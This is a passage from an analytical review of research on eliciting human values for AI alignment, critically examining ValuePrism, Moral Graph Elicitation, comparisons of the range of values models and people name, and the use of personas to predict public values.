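The reported figure is therefore slightly too low on privacy, but other matches were generous. The declaration says the law may limit people's rights to protect the rights of others, and the team matched this with "Legal autonomy", which sounds more like freedom from limits. A stricter reader would count fewer than 40 matches.

This is still the best evidence of coverage in the paper, because the declaration dates from 1948 and so was not based on GPT-4's lists. But GPT-4 had almost certainly learned the declaration's contents, since it is one of the most widely reproduced documents in the world. The test also counted a right as covered if GPT-4 had mentioned it for a single situation anywhere in the dataset, even though GPT-4 may have left it out of many others where it mattered.

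### Recognising a value and producing one

In all four studies, people read a machine-generated list of values and reacted to it. They had to recognise values, which is much easier than producing them. For example, most people can recognise far more words in a foreign language than they can recall when speaking it.

GPT-4's list for calling one's father on his birthday contains family bonds, happiness, respect, a duty of care and a duty to show appreciation, all of which support making the call. Most raters would approve all five and see nothing missing. But a woman whose father had beaten her might say, if asked before she saw the list, that she had a right to keep her distance. Any number of raters with kinder fathers could approve the list without revealing that omission.

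High approval is good evidence that the listed values are reasonable but weak evidence that the list is complete, because none of the four studies asked people what mattered to them before showing them a list. MGE starts with that question. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared models with people who wrote their reasons unprompted and found that the models drew on a narrower set of values.

Researchers who build similar datasets also usually test recognition, by asking people to judge values that a model has already named. For *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 graduate students judged whether the values a model had assigned to 120 dilemmas were appropriate. They approved 80.3% of the labels from one psychological theory and 83.5% of those from another. For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), two annotators reviewed 150 dilemmas and rated how strongly each generated value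 supported its action. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people would produce the same labels themselves. Twelve annotators read 1,000 short Russian texts, with two people judging each text. They picked the most prominent of the ten values in Schwartz's theory without seeing the label that two models had agreed on. At least one annotator chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did so for only 61.1%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 62.4%, so the models' labels were not unusually far from human judgment.

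The same judgments could therefore support a headline figure of either 95% or 61%. If the annotators had only been asked to approve each label, the figure might well have been close to 95%, since people can accept a label they would not have chosen. Even this study was a limited test of which values people would produce themselves, because the annotators could choose only from ten values.

### Has anyone repeated the studies?

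Other researchers have often used ValuePrism and Kaleido, but no known study has repeated the original human studies with a newer model or with people outside the United States. Sorensen's 2025 dissertation presents the same results without a new human study, and adds two limitations: most of the values are phrases of only a few words, and many of the situations are moral dilemmas. The approval rates are therefore still for lists that GPT-4 wrote between May and July 2023. Today's models are far more capable, but it is not known whether people would find their lists more complete.

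Later papers sometimes cite the original studies as evidence for more than those studies tested. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes Kaleido as "extensively validated with human annotations", but the original raters judged values for short descriptions of actions, whereas the paper applies Kaleido to written reasons. Five annotators reviewed how the paper grouped the extracted values, but not whether Kaleido had extracted the right ones.

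*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) introduces a separate tool, also called ValuePrism, that infers values from clinical decisions, and compares models with a panel of 25 doctors in the United States. The paper's results are not evidence about the ValuePrism dataset by Sorensen and colleagues.

Parappan and Henao (2026) come closest to a new check of the dataset in *Labels have Human Values*. They had a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, sort ValuePrism's entries into Schwartz's ten values. Ten psychologists then checked 3,000 of the results and marked 95% as correct. Each psychologist judged a different tenth of the sample, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed with one another. They also judged only whether an entry fit a value such as security or benevolence, not whether GPT-4 had left anything out.

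Parappan and Henao also call the text attached to ValuePrism's labels "rater rationales", meaning human raters' reasons for their judgments, but GPT-4 wrote those reasons, not the raters.

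## Did people accept the elicited graph?

Participants in the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) judged material developed from their own answers, whereas the people who checked ValuePrism judged lists that GPT-4 had written without them. In the table, the 71% figure comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier report on the MGE trial, and the other results come from the paper by Klingefjord and colleagues.

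| Share of participants | Result |
|---|---|
| 97% | Reached a values card in the interview |
| 95% | Felt that their card, after the merging of duplicates, represented them well |
| 89.1% | Felt well represented by the process |
| 89% | Thought their value had a fair position in the graph |
| 75.2% | Gained respect for the other participants |
| 71% | Found that the process clarified their thinking |
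| 70.3% | Learned something about other people's values |

These are high figures for a process about abortion, child discipline and the Capitol riot. Both parties strongly endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for, Republicans even more than Democrats, while Democrats gained more respect for other participants than Republicans did. The 97% is only a completion rate, though. The chatbot could help almost anyone produce a card, but the rate doesn't measure whether the card was accurate.

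The institute also reports that Republicans and Democrats often agreed that a third value was wiser than their own. To confirm this, it searched the data for cases where a Republican had voted for one value, a Democrat for another, and both had judged the same third value wiser. Each case shows only that two individuals agreed, and with hundreds of voters, some would turn up even if the parties mostly disagreed. A count of each party's votes on every link would be stronger evidence.

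### Feeling represented

One survey question was "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" A participant who disliked their own card could still answer yes because of the cards they had voted for. Participants could also edit their card until they were satisfied, so few had reason to reject it a few minutes later.

Klingefjord and colleagues checked whether people with strong ideological views, who might suspect the chatbot of trying to convert them, felt misrepresented. A language model scored each participant's first message from 1 to 5 for features such as political slogans and judgments about other people's lives. The scores did not correlate with answers to the survey question. This is reassuring, but a correlation is hard to detect when nearly everybody gives a high rating. The highest ideology score on the abortion prompt went to the participant behind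 the "Religious Adherence" card, who repeatedly asked for a condition that the card left out. If someone in that position answered "agree", the survey would not reveal the omission.

A stricter test would include decoys. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot over several weeks. A language model then answered questions about values as if it were the participant, and participants rated how much each of four unlabelled versions sounded like them, from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"). The version based on their chats scored 77, and one based on a values questionnaire they had filled in scored 73. A depersonalised version scored 51, and one designed to hold the opposite values scored 35. The 77 is informative because the opposite version scored so much lower.

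In the same study, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that an AI-made map of their conversations was accurate, but when they chose between two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one from their own questionnaire to the one the AI had inferred. This suggests that acceptance depends on how people are asked, but the evidence is weak because the map and the chart are different things and the participants were young people recruited through the researchers' networks. MGE participants never had to choose between their own card and a decoy, such as a card from a stranger's interview. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the 89.1% reflects accurate cards and how much reflects people's willingness to accept a sympathetic description of themselves.

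### A fair place in the graph

The paper describes the 89% result in three ways:

- In the abstract, 89% of participants thought the final moral graph was fair, even if their value did not win.
- In the main text, participants saw their own value with two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then said whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said it had.
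- In an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost to a wiser one endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

The main text gives the most detail about the procedure, and it supports a narrower claim than the other two. Participants who saw three cards could not judge a graph of 85. They could also call a card's position fair without preferring the card above it. Whoever wrote "Religious Adherence" might accept that most people would rank "Faith-anchored personal growth" higher and still think those people were wrong.

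The question also depended on the final graph, which did not exist until voting ended, so Klingefjord and colleagues presumably went back to participants later. They do not report how many replied.

Even on the narrow reading, this is a useful result that an ordinary vote would rarely provide. People whose value lost could see where it sat in the graph and which value had beaten it, and most accepted the outcome.

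### The comparison with Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two deliberations on Polis, the platform used for Collective Constitutional AI. Each had 300 participants, sampled to represent the United States, as the MGE group was. One repeated Collective Constitutional AI's general question about rules for a chatbot and reused 25 of its opening statements. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion, and its opening statements were the first 25 messages that MGE participants typed to their chatbot.

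MGE scored higher on every question the team considered relevant to legitimacy. Its participants were more likely to feel that their contributions expressed what they cared about, to trust the process, and to expect their contributions to have an appropriate place in the result.

The abortion deliberation is the better comparison because it keeps the topic the same, but it differed from MGE in other ways. The Polis group began with raw first messages, which often contain the slogans that MGE's interview is designed to replace, while the MGE group saw finished cards. MGE participants also chose which of three prompts to discuss. Above all, they talked with a chatbot that asked about their lives and thanked them for their answers, whereas Polis participants mostly vote on short statements. People might prefer the conversation regardless of what the researchers did with the results.

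A third group could separate these effects. Its members would have the same interview and receive the same kind of card, but then vote for cards directly instead of judging stories. If they were as satisfied as the MGE participants, the interview would explain MGE's advantage, and the graph would have added little to people's satisfaction with the process.

### Do the cards work outside their own prompt?

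An alignment target has to help with questions that nobody raised while people were building it. Participants chose cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two prompts 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that their cards can help with such questions.

If the cards are instead too generic to distinguish one situation from another, they fit poorly with the paper's claim that "values are highly contextual", which is one of its reasons for rejecting averaging.

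Klingefjord and colleagues could answer that one context can cover several prompts. "When advising someone in distress" might describe both the girl and the parent, so a card could be quite specific and still fit both. If so, cards about distress should transfer between those two prompts but not to the question about weapons. The paper gives only the combined figures, so we can't tell whether they do.

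Each participant saw six cards, and the way the software chose them makes the result harder to interpret. It started with the 12 cards that participants had selected most often when shown them and the 12 newest cards. From these, it showed the six that most closely resembled the participant's own card. Someone whose card was about curiosity would tend to see other cards about curiosity, whichever prompt they came from.

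Participants turned down about 62% of the cards, even though the software had picked cards that resembled their own. This counts against the idea that the cards are so bland that people would accept any of them. Despite the near-perfect tie, a test with 500 people seeing six cards each could easily have missed a real difference of three or four percentage points.

A better test would pick cards at random from each prompt and add some from an unrelated subject, such as cooking for guests. If people still chose 38% of the cooking cards for the abortion question, the cards would be too generic. If they rejected the cooking cards but accepted those from the parenting prompt, that would support the team's conclusion.

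### One card as evidence of expertise

The paper's abstract reports that MGE "often" brings experts' values to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. The paper presents one case in detail, the rise of the card "Informed Autonomy" under PageRank. Klingefjord and colleagues counted having had or considered an abortion as relevant expertise, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card in the 60 conversations that mentioned such experience.

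"Informed Autonomy" came from about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%). The other 47 or so produced 19 different cards. The paper does not report whether those cards rose or fell, or how common "Informed Autonomy" was among people without this experience. If it was equally common among them, its rise would show that a popular card did well, not that experts had persuaded anyone.

The participant who wrote the "Religious Adherence" card, and who recalled a time when they would have had an abortion, probably meets the same definition of an expert. Their card ranked below another in its branch of the graph. Anyone who used this participant as the test case would have concluded that MGE lowers the rank of experts' values.

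One case can show that the process is able to raise a card held by people with relevant experience, even when the card falls in a count of direct votes. To show that this happens regularly, researchers would have to define the experts before looking at the results, track all of their cards, and compare them with everyone else's. They would also need topics on which people agree about who the experts are. Someone who opposes abortion, for example, might name midwives or clergy instead.

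### Could the stories have produced the votes?

GPT-4's stories present each change of value as an improvement, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway voters. This affects the trial's most striking evidence of agreement. The Meaning Alignment Institute had enough votes to consider 71 possible links and dropped only two because people disagreed about which value was wiser. (The later paper reports 100 links in the final graph, so the two documents must count differently.) So little disagreement could mean that Americans share a sense of which values are wiser, or that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories and most readers go along with them.

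Reversing the stories would help to separate these explanations:

1. Take a pair of linked cards, such as discipline and curiosity.
2. Have the model write one story in which a person moves from discipline to curiosity and is glad of it, and another, equally long and warm, in which a person moves from curiosity to discipline.
3. Assign each participant one of the two stories at random.
4. Give a third group only the two cards and the context, with no story.
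5. Compare how often each group says that the change made the person wiser.

The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Outcome | "Wiser" after the story favouring curiosity | "Wiser" after the story favouring discipline |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the values | 80% | 20% |
| People follow the story | 80% | 80% |
| Some of both | 80% | 50% |

The original trial collected only the kind of figure in the middle column, which is the same in all three rows. In the second row, the majority rule for creating links would put curiosity above discipline or the reverse, depending on which story GPT-4 happened to write. The group without a story would show how much the stories change people's judgments. Some of that change could be legitimate, since a good story may help a reader understand what a card means.

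The institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day extend the graph while people check its reasoning. It writes that this would be safe only if the AI could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. Reversed stories would test whether an AI can do this, and the institute has published the software and prompts needed to write them.

There appears to be no published study that reverses MGE's stories. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues, who include all three of MGE's inventors, still used the original trial as their demonstration of the method.

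The closest evidence comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from the consequences of an action. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two, and measured how strongly each person relied on rules and on consequences before the discussion, just after it and two weeks later.

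Each chatbot moved people towards its own approach. Those who talked to the rule-based chatbot came to rely more on rules, with no significant change in their concern for consequences. The other group came to care more about consequences, with no significant change on rules. Just after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences, which are large effects. Two weeks later the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

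Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues. In that experiment, the chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was high and for strictness if it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, so the ratings could have changed without the chatbot's influence, although Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out.

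Lyu and colleagues found that the same model can persuade people in opposite directions on moral questions. Their experiment does not show that MGE's stories persuaded participants. Its chatbots argued with people through 20 dilemmas, while each MGE participant read three short stories and could answer "not sure". But the result makes it unsafe to assume that people's moral judgments would withstand a well-written case.

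Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews, which would reduce GPT-4's influence and might also reveal more disagreement. For example, the participant whose card was "Religious Adherence" described maturing by moving towards religious teaching, whereas personal conscience has more weight in the winning card in that branch.

### Judging items and judging a process

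All three raters approved 91% of ValuePrism's entries, which supports the claim that GPT-4's values are reasonable. In MGE, 89% of participants thought their value's position was fair, evidence that people who took part accepted how the process had treated them. The two percentages can't be compared directly because ValuePrism's raters judged individual entries, while MGE's participants mostly judged a process and their own place in it.

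The step closest to an item rating in the MGE trial was card selection, in which participants selected 38% of the cards they saw. ValuePrism's raters approved 97% of entries in individual ratings, and participants in its agreement survey agreed with 81%. These higher rates don't mean that GPT-4's values are better than those from the interviews, because a card had to seem wise to apply to a particular prompt, while an entry in ValuePrism's quality check only had to seem reasonable to somebody.

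MGE has better evidence on legitimacy than ValuePrism, whose raters had no part in creating the list and were never asked to authorise its use. But Klingefjord and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the process had consulted an appropriate group, and no one had yet used a model trained on the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute warned that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord later raised $5,550 towards fine-tuning an open model as a next step. There appear to be no published results on whether the public accepts a model trained on an elicited graph.

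Both projects also recruited in the United States. Klingefjord and colleagues say their interviews might work differently in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

Neither project compared its values with an independent record of what a public cares about. ValuePrism's participants could report a missing perspective. In MGE, people contributed their own values, which makes some omissions less likely, but they saw only a few of the 85 cards and so could not tell what the whole graph lacked. A simple check would be to count how many new cards the last 100 participants added. If they added many, the graph was far from complete. A test of both methods would need open-ended answers about the same situations from people who had seen neither GPT-4's list nor anyone's cards.

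## Do models name as wide a range of values as people?

People on advice forums explain what matters to them without first reading a model's list of values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Giuseppe Russo and three colleagues, used such explanations and found that models drew on a narrower set of values than people did. The paper's counts are stronger evidence of a difference in emphasis than of a gap in which values models can name.

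### Dilemmas from a Reddit forum

The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent of two can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but doesn't want to. A commenter might answer that family comes first, or that the children have the stronger claim.

The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with the replies. Language models train on Reddit and tend to side with the narrator, so the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 32 judgments each, or 51,776 in total. Each judgment contains a verdict and a reason.

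Ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, then judged the retold dilemmas. Each model answered each dilemma as many times as people had. It was prompted to act as an impartial evaluator, call the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and give a concise explanation. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them.

### From 3,783 expressions to 60 values

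The team turned these explanations into a list of values in four steps:

1. They ran Kaleido on every explanation, with its output restricted to values. This gave 3,783 distinct expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael".
2. Software grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters.
3. GPT-4o-mini named the clusters, removed redundant ones and moved expressions that belonged elsewhere.
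4. Five research assistants, all students, merged overlapping clusters and removed incoherent entries. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

The software's clusters were barely distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where scores near zero indicate overlap. The final boundaries therefore depend heavily on the judgments of GPT-4o-mini and the assistants. The assistants' instructions included an estimated time of 30 to 45 minutes for the task. To read all 3,783 expressions in 45 minutes, they would have had to read 84 a minute, so they probably relied heavily on the cluster names.

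The list has separate entries for care, compassion and nurturing, and for welfare and well-being, but none for religious faith. The closest is tradition. The published list has only 59 entries because it leaves out honesty, one of the most common values in the results.

### Which values came up most

Concentration is the share of all value mentions taken up by the few most frequent values. In this study it was far higher for models than for people:

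| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | Not in top ten |
| Freedom | Not in top ten | 2.1% |
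| Top ten together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values are the same for models and people, but the top ten make up a much larger share of models' mentions than of people's. The other 50 values each account for 1.3% of people's mentions on average, and 0.4% of models'.

The team also measured how widely the mentions were spread within each dilemma, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. On 300 further dilemmas not used to build the list, people averaged 0.55 and models 0.47.

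This gap is smaller than the top-ten shares suggest. If the scale's maximum is an even spread over all 60 values, 0.57 corresponds to about ten equally common values and 0.46 to between six and seven. People's reasons for any one dilemma are then only moderately more varied than models'. The two seem to differ more in how much their values change from one dilemma to the next. People bring up different values as the story changes, while models keep citing autonomy, care and well-being.

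The gap in entropy was widest for dilemmas on which people disagreed, perhaps partly because models often gave the same verdict almost every time. A model that always accepts an action is off by five percentage points if 95% of people accept it, and by 45 if 55% do. For the GPT models, the average difference from people's verdicts was 25 points overall and about 34 in the most divided cases. A model that always defends the refusal to pay a brother's tuition will mostly cite autonomy and the children's needs rather than family solidarity.

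### Concentration and coverage

High concentration doesn't prove low coverage. Here is an invented example for the lie that protects a friend's feelings, with 100 mentions from each source:

| | Honesty | Kindness | Trust | Loyalty | Religious duty | Share of top two | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 55% | – |
| Model A | 70 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 85% | 100% |
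| Model B | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 60% | 80% |

Model A's answers are concentrated on fewer values than Model B's, but they include every value that people named. Model B's answers are spread almost as evenly as people's, but they never include religion. A developer compiling a list of values should prefer Model A, since removing repetition is easier than finding what is missing. In a chatbot that gives each user one short answer, Model A's concentration is a problem, because most users would hear about honesty and little else.

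The results in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* look more like model A. The team listed the ten values that models most neglected relative to people. The top three were inclusivity, which people mentioned 41% more often, convenience (19%) and communication (16%). The models must have mentioned all ten values at least once, because these percentages can't be calculated otherwise. But the calculation could have excluded a value that no model ever mentioned. The team describes the values ranked below people's top 30 as "nearly absent" from the models' explanations.

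The figures for neglected values in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* need caution. Values outside the top ten account for 65% of people's mentions and 18% of models' mentions, so people's share for such a value should be about 3.5 times as large on average, yet the biggest reported difference is 41%. These figures could both be right if the percentages compare raw counts and the ten models produced many more mentions in total, but the paper does not report the totals. Four of the ten neglected values, including protection and prosperity, are also missing from the published list of 60. The paper's versions also contradict each other on the verdicts, with 63% of judgments siding with the person who posted in an earlier version and 63% going against them in the published one.

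### Is the comparison fair?

Kaleido may label models' explanations more reliably than people's. A model is likely to use words such as "autonomy", which Kaleido learned from the GPT-4 lists it was trained on. A commenter might instead write that the brother is a grown man who can get a loan. If Kaleido labels such language inconsistently, it will spread people's reasons over many labels and exaggerate their variety. It could also understate their variety by giving unusual concerns standard labels. To test this, a model could rewrite people's comments in formal prose without changing their reasons, and Kaleido could then label the new versions. If people's top-ten share rose sharply, style would explain part of the gap.

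People and models also read different texts. The commenters saw the full original posts, and the models saw abstracted retellings. When the team checked the retellings with 100 participants, readers of the two versions gave matching answers 86% to 92% of the time. But the questions covered basics such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. A retelling could lose a small detail that would make a reader think of punctuality or privacy, and those answers could still match.

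The team acknowledges that its Reddit data come from one English-language forum, probably reflect Anglo-American norms, and overrepresent people who are comfortable discussing private matters online. A broader public would probably raise more values, so the study probably understates the gap between models and people.

Sampling also affects the comparison. For each dilemma, about 32 different people gave one reason each, while each model gave about 32 reasons. Anybody who answered the same question 32 times would repeat themselves. The comparison is still a fair test of whether a model can stand in for a crowd, but it can't show that a model's outlook is narrower than a typical person's. To test that, researchers could compare a model with individual commenters who have each judged hundreds of dilemmas.

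The most important objection is that the models had to justify one verdict concisely, whereas the ValuePrism team had asked GPT-4 for any and all values that people might hold. A defense of refusing to pay tuition doesn't need to list everything that counts against refusing. The commenters didn't need to list everything either, so the task doesn't explain why the models' values were more concentrated than people's. But it also means the study never tested how many values a model would produce if asked for all of them.

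### Evidence without Kaleido or Reddit

Word associations offer another way to compare models with people. In this standard psychological test, people see a cue word and give the first words that come to mind. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the responses of some 90,000 English speakers with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to about 12,000 cues. For each cue, 100 people responded and the model was run 100 times.

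For a sample of moral words, people had almost always also given the model's most common answer, and they had given nearly 80% of its ten most common answers. Beyond these, people's answers were more varied. Their network of associations had 963,043 links, compared with 502,174 for the model, even though Xiang and colleagues had raised the model's randomness to bring its variety closer to people's.

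Some of the missing links were important. For "priest", one of the most common human answers that the model never gave was "pedophile", while the model's answers included "chapel" and "vatican". An association is not a value, but someone who links priests with pedophilia would probably mention child protection when asked about a church youth group. The results resemble those from the Reddit data, in that the model and people agreed on the most common answers but the model's other answers were less varied. This study also has one of the same weaknesses, because it compares 100 people with one model answering 100 times.

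In 2022, researchers asked 516 people, sampled to match the US population, and 140 AI practitioners to pick the five most important of 12 values for responsible AI. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, later put the same question to language models. The eight models they studied most closely chose fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and privacy, which were also the practitioners' top five. The public's top five included performance instead of fairness.

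The eight models chose those five values about 95% of the time. That concentration is extreme, but Yamani and colleagues had picked these models because they answered most consistently, so their choices were bound to vary little. But when the team asked how important various values were in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, the models rated performance highest overall. Whether a value appears in a model's answer can therefore depend on the question.

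### Do different models neglect the same values?

Different models may neglect many of the same values, so combining several might not recover most of the range. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured similarity with embeddings. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

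Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had similarity scores above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that their comparison with unrelated answers is not a matched baseline.

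Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from crowdworkers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. A group of people might also favour comparing time to a river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors. The Reddit study is stronger on this point because it has a human comparison, though an imperfect one.

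Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and in 85.1% of those that gave only one metaphor. The answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that gave several. Although the test was about metaphors rather than morals, it illustrates why an explanation of one verdict may reveal only a small part of what a model can produce.

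#### Asking for several answers

There is similar evidence for values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers to everyday requests. Some answers were written to reflect opposite ends of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival values") to self-expression. For instance, someone who tells a chatbot about a loss might prefer an answer that draws on their faith or one that says healing takes time.

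People's preferences varied widely in every country. The team had 21 models answer the same requests freely in English, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. Nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The comparison is somewhat uneven because people only had to recognise an answer they liked, while models had to produce one.

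When the researchers sampled four separate answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named no particular values. One model given this instruction did better than ordinary sampling from all 21 models.

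Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned about other values but don't express them by default. Their results fit this conclusion and are the best evidence that a model's narrow answers understate what it could list. But even when the models were asked for diversity, the four answers contained nothing traditional 40% of the time. The test also covers only four broad kinds of value, so a model could pass it by mentioning religion in general and still miss what a particular religious minority would say.

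### Measuring coverage directly

No group of people thinks of everything, and a proper test of coverage has to allow for that. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) take two groups of human answers of equal size. They count how many answers in the first group have a close match in the second, and then how many have a close match among the same number of model answers. The tasks were to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, name words with unrelated meanings, and write Harry Potter fan fiction.

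| Task | Covered by other people | Covered by a model, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 89% | 35% |
| Unrelated words | 89% | 39% |
| Fan fiction | 89% | 47% |

Raising the models' randomness increased their coverage to between 50% and 55%. Each additional model helped less, and the combined answers still covered less than the second group of people did. The shortfall was largest for the answers least like what other people had written. If values follow the same pattern, a generated list is most likely to leave out the concerns of people with uncommon views.

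This result may well not carry over to the values that today's best models name. Yang and colleagues tested creativity, not values, and used five open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are far less capable. They also sampled each answer separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for many different answers at once made a large difference.

A stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5, did much better on a different task. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested models by having them write book reviews in the voices of different people. Gemini mentioned 98% of the kinds of things that human reviewers discussed. But every model covered a considerably smaller share of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that make up a reviewer's outlook. Similarly, a list of values might include faith, loyalty and honesty but miss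 the view of someone who thinks loyalty to a friend is a religious duty and sometimes requires a lie.

Coverage is also easy to inflate. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can seem more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. A model that listed 500 values for the lie to a friend would cover almost everything, but most of the list would be useless. The survey adds that the result depends on who supplied the views a model is supposed to cover. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measures both which topics a model mentions on an issue and how much weight each one gets. Applied to values, this method would distinguish a model that never mentions faith from one that mentions it too rarely.

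No published study of values appears to have asked two groups of people and a current model to list everything that matters in the same dilemmas, then had human judges match the lists without knowing who wrote them. In such a study, if the model's list matched the first group's about as well as the second group's did, and people rejected few of the model's entries, its coverage would be about as good as that of another group of the same size.

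### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence is in English, and a developer might hope to find more variety by asking in other languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini and 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Respondents rate from 1 to 10 how far actions such as divorce, bribery and political violence can be justified. The researchers asked the model each question ten times in every language the surveys had used and compared its answers with each country's average.

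The model's answers changed with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated how much those countries differ from the rest of the world. On abortion, divorce and similar issues, the answers clustered around typical Western ratings whatever the language. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model more or less permissive than people elsewhere. The model's ratings of bribery and tax evasion were negative almost everywhere, and more strongly so than people's. Political violence, which most publics reject, was the exception, because the model's ratings of it varied more from country to country than people's did.

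These ratings cover only actions listed in the surveys, so they don't measure how many values a model can name. They also come from one small, older model, and comparing averages doesn't measure disagreement within a country. Zhang and colleagues found somewhat more variation between languages. Their models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. Switching languages can therefore bring out different values, but Vicario and colleagues give good reason not to assume that speakers of the language hold them.

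## Can a model given human data predict a public's values?

Models given no data about the people they answer for tend to repeat a few common values. Researchers have tried to correct this by first giving the model human data, from a line stating someone's age and sex to the transcript of a two-hour interview. Predictions have improved very little with descriptions of who people are and much more with records of what they think, but somebody has to collect those records from the public.

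### Personas

A demographic persona is a short description, such as "a 45-year-old woman who votes conservative", that a researcher adds to the prompt before asking the model to answer as that person. The method is cheap because researchers need only demographic data about the population, which a census can supply, and don't have to survey people's opinions.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested two kinds of persona on its Reddit dilemmas. One gave the model an age and a gender, drawn at random in the proportions users reported. The other gave it scores for age, gender and political leaning, inferred from the other forums where the commenters posted. The paper then compared the share of the model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of people who did. The average gap was 29 percentage points with the reported attributes and 27 with the inferred ones. GPT models without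 a persona were off by 23 to 25 points, so personas did not help and may have made the predictions slightly worse.

Personas can also bring out stereotypes. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 681 people various replies to real requests for advice and gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They kept the replies that appealed to people with a particular value. They then had GPT-4o answer as men, women and members of other groups, rating how closely each reply matched its own thoughts, and compared the results with data on 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

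| Difference in score | GPT-4o's personas | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, men minus women | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| Self-direction, men minus women | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.74 | +0.03 |
| Stimulation, left minus right | +0.39 | +0.07 |

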